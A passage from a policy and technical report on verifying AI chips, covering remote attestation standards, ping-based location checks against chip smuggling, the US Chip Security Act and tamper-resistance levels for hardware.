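*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the internet standard-setters as RFC 9334, defines a common vocabulary for these steps. The chip is the attester, the server that checks its evidence is the verifier, and the licence issuer, which acts on the verifier's result, is the relying party. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the chip's ability to produce trustworthy evidence. The document sets out which parties must trust which others, but does not define a message format.

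It also describes two ways to have the evidence checked. In the "background check" model, the relying party forwards the chip's evidence to a verifier and receives a verdict. In the "passport" model, the chip gets a signed verdict from the verifier and can show it to several relying parties. The passport model would suit an agreement among many governments, since each could read the same form of verdict without understanding every vendor's evidence. But they would all depend on whoever ran the verifier, and a chip could not renew its verdict while the verifier was unreachable.

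### What the existing specifications settle

The oldest of the main specifications is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), published as ISO/IEC 11889 despite objections from China. A TPM is a small security processor, often a separate chip on the circuit board, that stores hashes in registers and signs them. Software can add to a register but cannot rewrite it, because the TPM hashes the old value together with each new measurement and stores the result. But as Birkholz and colleagues note, a TPM does not collect measurements itself, so its signature is only as trustworthy as the component that supplies them. An owner with physical access can also tamper with the wiring between two chips, which is one reason to put the root of trust inside the accelerator.

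The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from the same industry group as the TPM, makes a chip's keys depend on its software. Each chip has a unique secret. At every stage of start-up, the current layer of software combines its own secret with the hash of the next layer, using a keyed hash function called HMAC:

next layer's secret = HMAC(this layer's secret, hash of the next layer)

The next layer's signing key is derived from its secret, so altered firmware gets a different key and a certificate that shows the altered hash. DICE also limits the damage if an attacker steals a key from faulty firmware. The vendor can release an update, and the updated chip derives a new key that the attacker cannot calculate without the secret of the layer below.

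DMTF, an industry association for systems management, wrote the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) to define how components inside a server, such as an accelerator and the controller that manages the machine, exchange evidence of their identity and software. The two devices first agree on a version and on signature algorithms, and then separate messages request proof of identity and signed measurements. In February 2026 SPDM became an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), through a procedure that lets the joint committee JTC 1 adopt texts drafted elsewhere. This procedure can give consortium standards the formal standing they normally lack. SPDM does not specify what a device should do with the evidence it receives.

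Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that vendors can build into their own chips. It uses DICE for its keys and can sign SPDM messages. A committee of the founding companies (AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts the project. Outsiders can read the design and contribute to it. Caliptra measures its own firmware, but the rest of the chip has to submit its measurements to Caliptra. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, lists false measurements from the surrounding chip among the threats, so using Caliptra does not remove the need to trust the vendor's closed design around it.

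SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, written soon after the project's launch in 2022, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in every processor, networking and storage chip for their data centres. At the end of 2025, ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* found that no vendor had yet announced a product line. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* reported that in 2026 Rambus began shipping a security block built around an unmodified Caliptra core. PUFsecurity (2026) sells parts for Caliptra, which have passed an independent test of their resistance to physical attack. Its list of adopters includes server-management chips from ASPEED, security systems from several memory makers and some networking chips. Neither EE World nor PUFsecurity names an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra.

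### Where existing standards fall short

Ruiloba Portilla collected 84 standards and specifications from 19 organisations and checked them against what an inspector of AI data centres would need. Only 12 apply specifically to graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The counts are approximate because AI tools did much of the searching and sorting, with human checks. The table shows the main results.

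| What an inspector needs | What the surveyed standards offer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A root of trust and secure boot | Ten standards, most of them highly relevant | Little |
| Proof of which software started | 17 attestation protocols | One protocol that works across vendors' protected environments |
| Proof that running software is still intact | One standard, of low relevance | A consistent way to check without a restart |
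| Records of what a server did | Protected environments in which to keep records | A format for tamper-evident activity logs |
| Spot checks of those records | Protected servers on which to repeat work | Rules for sampling and for the confidence required |
| Summaries that protect trade secrets | Protected environments in which to compute them | A method for producing the summaries |

Standards cover a chip's startup better than the weeks of work that follow. Much of the field grew out of protecting data on ordinary processors and phones, where the owner of the data wants the protection to succeed. An inspector, however, needs evidence that the owner may prefer to hide.

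### Who publishes the known good values

RFC 9334 assumes that a manufacturer will usually supply the reference values. The details were outside the working group's scope when it wrote the document. A later draft, listed in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, expands on them but does not define a message format.

A foreign inspector who checks a chip against the manufacturer's list learns only that it runs what the manufacturer shipped. If the vendor hid a way to reset the counter in its firmware and published the hash, every chip running that firmware would pass. Inspectors need to know that the hash matches source code that someone they trust has read. If the same source always compiles to the same file, an American and a Chinese laboratory can each compile the firmware and check that its hash matches the published one. Ruiloba Portilla describes other options,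 including co-signature by several reviewers inside the company and review by trusted software in a protected environment. Both keep the code private, but inspectors would have to trust the company in the first case and the reviewing software in the second, so rival governments would probably insist on reading the code themselves.

The list also has to be practical to maintain. If a server contains ten components with their own firmware and inspectors accept three versions of each, there are 3^10, or 59,049, acceptable combinations. Inspectors would do better to approve each component's versions separately, which takes 30 entries. For the firmware that manages servers, one proposal in the conference programme published by CHIPS Alliance (2026) would also enter every package in a public log that allows additions but no changes. A server could then prove that each package it runs is in the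 log, which would make it hard for a vendor to secretly give one customer a special version.

### Thousands of chips at once

A large training run can use more than 100,000 chips, and a verifier would struggle to contact each one separately. RFC 9334 allows one device to collect signed evidence from many others and pass it on. Its example is a network router whose main module reports for the rest. An AI rack could work the same way. According to NAND Research, AMD's Helios rack holds 72 GPUs and 18 ordinary processors, so the device collecting the evidence would pass on up to 90 statements, and 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,389 racks. Products are beginning to appear. Help Net Security's *Lattice Sentry 5.0 brings quantum-resistant firmware security to AI data centers* (2026) describes a security package for server makers that includes attestation of many devices in a rack.

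Because every chip signs its own evidence, a dishonest lead device cannot invent an approved chip, but it can leave one out. Group attestation therefore shows that the listed chips are approved, but not that the list is complete. Enforcing a cap on how many chips an operator may link requires a complete list.

The chips could help to close this gap by each signing a list of its neighbours. A link cap would already require them to check one another's identity when they connect, which SPDM supports, and they could sign the lists after that check. If chip A lists chip B but the operator's report omits it, the inspector knows to ask about chip B. Under RFC 9334, the lead device is expected to describe the layout of the whole system, but none of the specifications above defines a signed list of neighbours.

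### Withdrawing trust in a key

If someone extracts a chip's private key, an ordinary computer can impersonate the chip when answering challenges. It could report that the chip is idle while the real chip, disconnected from the inspector's network, trains a model. The verifier must be able to permanently reject that one identity.

Replacing or revoking a chip's identity is awkward under existing arrangements. CHIPS Alliance explains that a Caliptra chip's factory identity cannot be renewed, and the specification sets its certificate to expire at the end of the year 9999. Owners can create a second identity by adding their own random data, but the chip has only two slots for that data, made of fuses that can be used only once. No general service exists for revoking the second identity, so owners have to keep a list of the identities they accept or revoke an authority higher up the certificate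 chain. If that authority had certified 100,000 chips, revoking it over one leaked key would also shut out the other 99,999.

An owner protecting its own machines can keep such a list, but under a limit on AI the owner is the party being inspected, so someone else would have to keep it. A method described by CHIPS Alliance may make that easier. It lets data-centre operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates through SPDM, and engineers expect it to become part of SPDM 1.5. An inspectorate could use the same method to issue its own certificate to each chip, and then withdraw one certificate without affecting the others.

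### Signatures that survive quantum computers

Most device certificates rely on signatures such as ECDSA, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a computer could calculate a chip's private key from the public key in its certificate, without physical access to the chip. Vendors have to prepare for this before manufacture because nobody can later change the read-only code that starts the chain of trust.

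Most of these specifications favour ML-DSA, a NIST-approved signature scheme, as the replacement. At its highest security level, a signature takes up 4,627 bytes, against 96 for the comparable ECDSA version. OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project for security chips, explains that the new methods are hard to fit on small devices because they need larger keys and more computation, and that protecting them from physical attack takes further work. Caliptra 2.1 signs each certificate with both schemes, so a forger would have to break both, provided that inspectors reject any certificate with only one signature.

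International standards lag in adopting quantum-resistant signatures. DMTF published version 1.4 of SPDM in May 2025, and PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management* describes it as the first to support quantum-resistant authentication. Nine months later, ISO and IEC published version 1.3.1, which lists only older signature schemes that are not quantum-resistant, including China's SM2 and the usual Western ones. An agreement that cited only the ISO text would therefore adopt signatures that its members already planned to abandon. An agreement that required quantum-resistant signatures would also have to forbid devices from falling back on an older scheme, because SPDM lets the two sides negotiate which to use. The IEEE is amending its device-identity standard to add ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, and IEEE 802.1's *P802.1AReg Support for ML-DSA* cites expected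 demand from government buyers.

### Approved firmware, forbidden job

Firmware verification shows which firmware a chip runs, but not what the chip is used for. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 accelerators and uses them for a training run that an agreement forbids. Every chip runs approved firmware, the nonces are fresh, the signatures are valid and the hashes match, so the chips correctly pass verification. They would also pass if they were running a weather forecast or a chatbot, because the firmware would be the same.

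The simplest fix is to include an operation counter in the approved firmware. A matching hash then shows that the counter was running, and the chip can sign the count along with the hashes. RFC 9334 allows evidence to include such readings, and SPDM allows vendor-defined messages. The parties would still have to agree on what the readings mean.

A standard would also have to rule out stale readings. A nonce proves that the chip signed its report after the challenge, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values inside may be much older. If the firmware saved the counter's value at start-up and signed that value a month later, the report could omit a month of work. The standard should therefore require the chip to read the counter when it signs. Each report should also begin at the total where the last one ended, so that a missing period shows up as a gap.

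An operation counter detects a job that is too big, but not a small job of a forbidden kind or a large one divided among ten customers. To detect those, inspectors need a description of the work. The signed record that stays with a model could hold hashes of each job's program, settings, starting weights and finished weights, along with the operation count and the times. Inspectors could then match the finished weights of one job to the starting weights of the next. A hash of the program alone is not enough, because the same program can train a permitted model or a forbidden one depending on its settings. Researchers also edit their code constantly, so a list of approved programs would soon be out of date.

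Ruiloba Portilla sets out two ways to make such records credible. The servers can run the logging software in a protected environment and attest to it, which gives strong evidence but is expensive at scale. Or the operator can keep ordinary logs, and the inspector can repeat a random sample of the work on separate trusted servers. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Sampling cannot find work that the operator never logged, so the inspector would also have to compare the logs with the chips' signed totals.

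Ruiloba Portilla suggests starting with the ordinary processors that assign jobs to the accelerators, because the standards for those processors are more mature. That could work before accelerators have full protection of their own, but only if the accelerators refused jobs from any processor that had not attested. Otherwise the operator could connect an unmonitored machine and send a forbidden job from there.

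Even a complete record would not be enough to enforce some rules. A bank and a criminal might each fine-tune a model to find flaws in software, using the same program, similar data and the same number of operations. The two jobs would differ only in the customer's identity and intentions, which the cloud company can check better than the chip can.

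## Checking where a chip is

A chip can help to show which country it is in, though not whether its user is a bank or a criminal. Export controls depend on a chip's location, because a chip that a vendor may legally sell to a company in Malaysia becomes contraband once someone ships it on to China. Ping-based location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a message to estimate how far away it is. It is the hardware check closest to becoming compulsory under US law.

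### How many chips reach China illegally

An AI chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and someone could divert it at each sale. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said that indictments and press investigations had revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

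*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds direct evidence that chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s had been diverted or were missing by the end of 2025. It puts the true total between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total computing power.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Smugglers would have moved about 600,000 H100-equivalents if the known cases were half the total, and about 3 million if they were a tenth. Epoch AI's median implies that the known cases are a little under half.

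Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long disputed that chip diversion was a problem, and a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee quotes his claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told the same committee that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, the Los Angeles Times reports in *'I need to be more careful'* (2026).

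### How a delay becomes a distance

The check uses landmarks, which are servers at known places, run by someone the inspector trusts.

1. A landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce and returns it.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The inspector converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark.
5. Other landmarks repeat the test, and the chip must lie where all the resulting circles overlap.

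Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply in 4 ms, the chip is within 400 km, an area that includes the data centres in neighbouring Johor, Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms.

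The result is only an upper bound on the chip's distance, because indirect cables, busy routers or the chip's owner can delay a reply, but nothing can make it travel faster than light. A reply that takes 30 ms might come from Shenzhen or from a building next door with a bad connection. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away, so a slow reply is not evidence of smuggling. Routing the traffic through a computer in Singapore does not help a smuggler in Shenzhen, because the nonce still has to reach the chip and the signature still has to come back, so the detour only adds time.

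The formula needs two corrections before anyone could rely on it against a determined opponent. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, so an owner who used one could keep the chip up to 1,500 km away and still answer in 10 ms. A cautious standard would use this higher speed. The chip also needs time to sign, and if signing takes 4 ms and the landmark makes no allowance for it, the bound grows by 400 km even at fibre speed. To avoid this, the chip could commit to a secret value beforehand, answer the nonce at once with a simple combination of the two, and sign the whole exchange after the timing ends.

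The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes locating a chip by timing pings to a dozen or more widely spaced landmarks, and points out that businesses have located machines in similar ways for years. Published tests of delay-based methods have reached a median error under 100 km, which is precise enough to show which country most chips are in, but not which building.

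The method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key, because a computer with the key could impersonate the chip from right beside a landmark. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its silicon, which are harder to copy than a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. It has not been tested on hundreds of thousands of chips, and a chip's behaviour also shifts with temperature and age.

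### Self-reports, inspections and what they cost

The owner of a chip can report its location through an inventory system or a satellite navigation receiver, but can also falsify the report by entering a false address or feeding the receiver a false signal. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from a US think tank, stresses that the verification method must withstand people with a strong motive to give misleading locations. Checking location by pinging the chip does not depend on the owner's honesty, provided the chip's key is secure.

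Chips can also be checked physically. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how vendors once had employees watch a production run and follow the chips to their destination, accounting for every sealed crate, but this is expensive and open to abuse. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But if the tracker is in the crate, a smuggler who unpacks the servers leaves it behind.

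An inspection also shows only where the chips were that day. In November 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had counted all of its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under US investigation for suspected diversion. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that some of those chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that it had not diverted the chips. Even a correct count could not settle the dispute, because someone could have moved the chips afterwards.

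*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 CSET study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared these options on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Inspections by post or video, inventory tools, satellite positioning and estimates based on which networks a chip connects to all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios of cost and detection. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them.

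CSET's *Export Controls* page summarises the recommendation as a ping system supplemented by small numbers of physical inspections. Made-up numbers show why the combination works. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sites have diverted their chips. Inspectors who visit 50 sites at random will find one of the 20 on average. If pings first clear 940 sites and leave 60 unexplained, including the 20, inspectors who visit 50 of those 60 will find about 17.

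### Chips that do not answer

Feldgoise calls the limitations of pings serious, and the hardest to deal with is that a chip may not reply. A chip can reply to a ping only if it has power, working firmware and a connection to the landmarks. Chips sit in warehouses for months before a data centre is ready, spend weeks in transit or repair, and sometimes break. Some banks and government agencies keep their machines off the internet. A smuggler would also keep a stolen chip disconnected from the landmarks, so an inspector can't tell from a missing reply whether a chip has been smuggled or is in a warehouse.

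Pings detect smuggling mostly by elimination. They confirm that some chips are where they should be and leave the others to be investigated. This is useful only if the inspector has a registry of which chips exist and who bought them, because otherwise nobody would notice that a chip had never responded. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* presents the method as a way to direct a limited number of investigators towards suspicious activity.

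A renewable licence would remove the ambiguity by stopping every chip that stayed silent, but American legislators have so far avoided requiring one.

### From optional software to a condition of sale

Nvidia's optional location software of December 2025 became part of a product called Fleet Intelligence, which the company at first presented mainly as a tool for managing data centres. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it became generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and the program sends data about the chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The tool supports Hopper chips, such as the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Its cryptographic attestation covers only Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so its report on an H100 depends on software that the customer controls.

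In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the tool if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the tool remained voluntary elsewhere and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

On 30 November, three days before Huang's public testimony, Nvidia went further and announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as one leading training run uses. Nvidia also promised to keep checking equipment at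 customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia's announcement gave no start date and did not explain how the company would check locations during government audits, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. The requirement applies to neoclouds, so a shell company that bought servers through a reseller and never offered cloud services would fall outside it.

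Some sellers see an advantage in the requirement. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for chips. He also worried that new rules would delay honest buyers.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, according to the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill and sent it to the full House on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Accounts of the vote differ. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* tracker records 42 votes to none,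 while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The committee's announcement gives no count.

Supporters then tried to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, gave it on 3 December 2026. Negotiators had made minimal changes to the Act and to two related bills. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, so the Act was not yet law.

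The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June shows how it would work. The Commerce Department would have to report on possible mechanisms within 210 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the Act took effect at the end of December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027 and the rule at the end of that year. After that, covered chips sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has diverted them. Commerce could accept any of the following, and could set different requirements for different regions and buyers:

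- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic declarations by a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- pings to a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms that give "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

The text calls the declarations "attestations", but these are statements by companies, with none of the cryptography described earlier.

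The final rule could also require companies to report a chip if a mechanism still fails to confirm its location after a reasonable time for repairs. The department could keep a register of each covered chip's location and user. But the Act would not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical hardware changes to verify location. It would exempt chips inside the United States and those not meant for data centres. The Act would mandate verification but leave enforcement to investigators and courts.

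### The arguments over the Act

The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they will not end up with the Chinese military. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, lacks a reliable way to know where chips go after the first export.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that they could build them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this account and never put it in writing. Nvidia now sells access to its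 chips on condition that neoclouds use location software, so the claim of infeasibility is hard to defend, though nobody has tested such software against smugglers.

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Suspicion of hidden controls dates back at least to the US government's Clipper encryption chip in the 1990s, and China recently questioned Nvidia about them. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch and that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are. A ping by itself gives a landmark no control over a chip, because the chip only receives a random number and returns a signature. Customers still have to trust that the vendor's firmware does nothing else.

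Opponents also fear that foreign buyers will choose Chinese chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the Act with a 1998 law that put American communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts. According to the article, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those sales grew before any location requirement existed, so they are better evidence about export restrictions in general than about location checks. The Act would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness. The department would also have to consider whether chips with the mechanisms could be exported to more countries, which would give buyers a reason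 to want them.

A stronger objection is that a chip's location reveals little about how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases. This is why Avellar and Grunewald treat verifying the user and verifying the use as separate tasks. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules on remote access that also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Those rules address the gap more directly than a location check could.

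Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the Act as too weak. The Act calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Commerce could fix this in its rule, because "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits. An owner could also use borrowed chips to pass an announced audit, unless inspectors made each chip prove its identity instead of reading the label on its case.

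### What a common specification would have to fix

Each vendor could meet the Act in its own way, leaving inspectors with several systems that define a successful check differently. A standard would first need to define the required precision relative to borders. Showing that a chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore easily rules out mainland China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so to rule out China, a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 ms at fibre speed, or about 0.9 ms at the speed of light in air. Ordinary connections and signing delays could easily use up that time. The standard could instead require landmarks close to data centres in border regions, or accept inspections there.

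A landmark whose operator was bribed or hacked could record a fast reply that never happened, so the standard should require agreement between at least two landmarks under separate control. It should also specify how landmarks keep their clocks accurate and how inspectors confirm the landmarks' locations.

Pinging each of 100,000 chips daily from 12 landmarks takes only 1.2 million pings a day, or about 14 a second. Following up failures takes more work. If one chip in a thousand missed its daily check for innocent reasons, a fleet of that size would produce 100 alerts a day. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to add work for the equivalent of only 10 full-time staff at the bureau, who would also write the rules and process licences. A standard therefore needs a grace period, perhaps two weeks, before a missed check is reported, though this would also give smugglers a head start.

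To protect privacy, the vendor or an independent verifier could keep the exact delays and network addresses and give the regulator only a signed statement that the chip is inside its permitted region. This resembles the passport model for attestation. A central register with the location of every covered chip would be valuable to a thief or a military planner, so the standard should limit who can read the detailed records and how long anyone keeps them.

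The treatment of silence matters most, because smuggled chips will be among those that do not answer. A specification could ask for different evidence according to the owner's explanation:

| Explanation for silence | Evidence a standard could require |
|---|---|
| In storage | Serial numbers and address in advance; a random sample switched on and pinged |
| In transit or repair | Shipping or repair records and a date for the next ping |
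| Kept off the internet | Unannounced inspections, with each sampled chip proving its identity |
| Broken or destroyed | The damaged chip, or proof of supervised destruction |
| No explanation | A report to the regulator when the grace period ends |

If 1 per cent of stored chips are missing, a random sample of 300 will usually include at least one missing chip, and the same is true of entries in an operator's logs. The owner should learn which chips are in the sample only when the test begins, and should then have too little time to bring a missing chip back from China.

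## Resistance to tampering and how it is tested

A signed count, an attested firmware version and a timed reply can be trusted only if nobody has copied the chip's private key or altered its circuits. The owner can take the chip to a workshop and open it, so a standard has to specify how well the hardware must resist tampering by its owner and how a laboratory can test that.

### Evidence, response and resistance

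Engineers treat "tamper-proof" as an aspiration and prefer narrower terms (Smith, 2011, *Tamper Evidence*). Tamper-evident hardware shows lasting physical signs of interference, such as a broken seal, that a later inspection can find. Tamper-responsive hardware uses sensors to detect interference as it happens, then erases its keys or disables the device. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to interfere with, for example because of a hard coating, but it may neither record an attack nor react to one.

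The purpose of a limit determines which kind it needs:

| Aim | What the hardware needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Show that past reports were true | Tamper evidence and regular inspections | An inspector who finds a broken seal months later has still found a violation |
| Guarantee that a limit will hold in future | A response that permanently disables the accelerator | An owner who has openly left the agreement no longer fears inspectors |
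| Keep a model or a key secret | A response that erases it immediately | Nobody can recall a copy |

Resistance helps with all three aims because it slows the attacker down. A response works only if the sensors react before the attacker can disable them, and a hard casing gives them time to do so.

### When detection is enough

Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right goal for limits on AI, even between states. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material, watch it with cameras and visit the sites. The agency cannot physically stop a government from diverting uranium, but it can make detection likely.

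The argument depends on scale, because a government that wanted to train a large model secretly would need thousands of altered chips, each of which would be evidence. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Secrecy also gets harder as more people take part. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company cheating a domestic regulator would rely on a few trusted employees and alter only as many devices as it could plausibly report lost, but they allow that a state cheating on a treaty might use hundreds of specialists.

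They are less confident than Ansari that physical attacks will stay slow. A state that found a weakness could make the attack routine, and its speed would depend on the equipment, the success rate and the time per chip. Nobody has published reliable figures for these. If one workstation could alter one chip a day, fifty could alter 10,000 H100s in 200 days, and those chips could perform 10^26 operations in another 117 days. The whole violation would take about ten and a half months, so an annual inspection could come after the model was finished. The interval between inspections should therefore be shorter than the time an attacker would need, and a standard can set that interval only if laboratories measure how long an attack takes per chip.

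### One opened chip and a leaked model

Detecting tampering is not enough when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie and Aarne point out that evading a licence might require altering thousands or millions of accelerators, whereas stealing data might require altering only one.

Suppose a company runs its most capable model on 100,000 sealed accelerators in a foreign data centre. Someone there opens one, extracts the key that protects the weights and copies the model to computers that no agreement covers. Inspectors who check 300 accelerators at random have a 0.3 per cent chance of including the opened one. Even if the inspectors find it, the thief still has the model and can run it without the company's safeguards or pass it on. The thief may also live in a country that will not punish the theft.

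A trillion-parameter model is too big for one accelerator to hold, so a thief who breaks into one might get only part of the model. But an accelerator also holds keys for communicating with its neighbours. In the cluster design that Petrie and Aarne describe, each device encrypts everything it sends with a single key that all its recipients share. A thief with one recipient's keys could therefore read all the traffic from the devices that send to it, including traffic meant for other devices. A standard should limit how much traffic the keys in any one device can decrypt.

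Petrie and Aarne recommend that a device protect its secrets by erasing its data and keys when it detects tampering. Each accelerator would also send frequent "all OK" signals so that someone could investigate any accelerator that stopped sending them. A standard could accept tamper evidence for chips that only report their use and require a tamper response for chips that hold the weights of the most capable models.

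### The four levels of ISO/IEC 19790 and FIPS 140-3

The best-known scale for this kind of protection applies to cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign. ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), the third edition of ISO/IEC 19790, defines up to four levels in each of 11 areas, including physical security, self-tests and the management of secrets. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for modules that protect sensitive but unclassified information, takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790. A module can have different levels in different areas. For example, Apple has submitted a key store as level 2 with level 3 physical security.

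AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for the company's customers, and an overview by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) describe the physical requirements:

| Level | Physical protection | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | None |
| 2 | An opaque covering that shows traces of tampering | Tamper-evident |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with sensors on covers and doors that trigger erasure of secrets | Tamper-responsive at the openings |
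| 4 | Sensors around the whole enclosure, and protection against extreme conditions and deliberately induced faults | Tamper-responsive throughout |

Few products have the top rating, level 4. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and could not tell whether these would withstand an attack by a state.

The levels leave a gap for limits on AI, because a module at level 3 or 4 has to erase its secrets but the machine it supervises can go on running. If an accelerator could work without its guarantee processor, an owner who broke the casing could no longer sign reports but would keep all the computing power. A standard for AI chips would also have to require the accelerator to stop working once the module's secrets are erased. ISO/IEC also warns that conformity "is not sufficient to ensure that a module is secure", and expects the owners of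 sensitive information to assess their own risks.

The 2025 edition includes attestation and has a new annex on secure development and manufacturing, both of which would be useful for AI chips. But the US programme still tests against the 2012 edition, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*. atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* reports that one speaker at the industry conference discussed "gray areas" in the new edition that need interpretation. An agreement on AI chips would therefore have to name the edition it means. It could also draw on ISO/IEC's *Testing cryptographic modules in their field* (2025), which has checklists for modules already in use, because an inspector in a data centre needs those more than tests of a new sample.

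### Common Criteria and OCP S.A.F.E.

Under the Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, the vendor writes down what the product protects and against whom, often following a profile that buyers and governments have agreed on for that type of product. A laboratory then checks those claims. Seven assurance levels describe how thorough the check was, and none of them requires a fixed list of protections.

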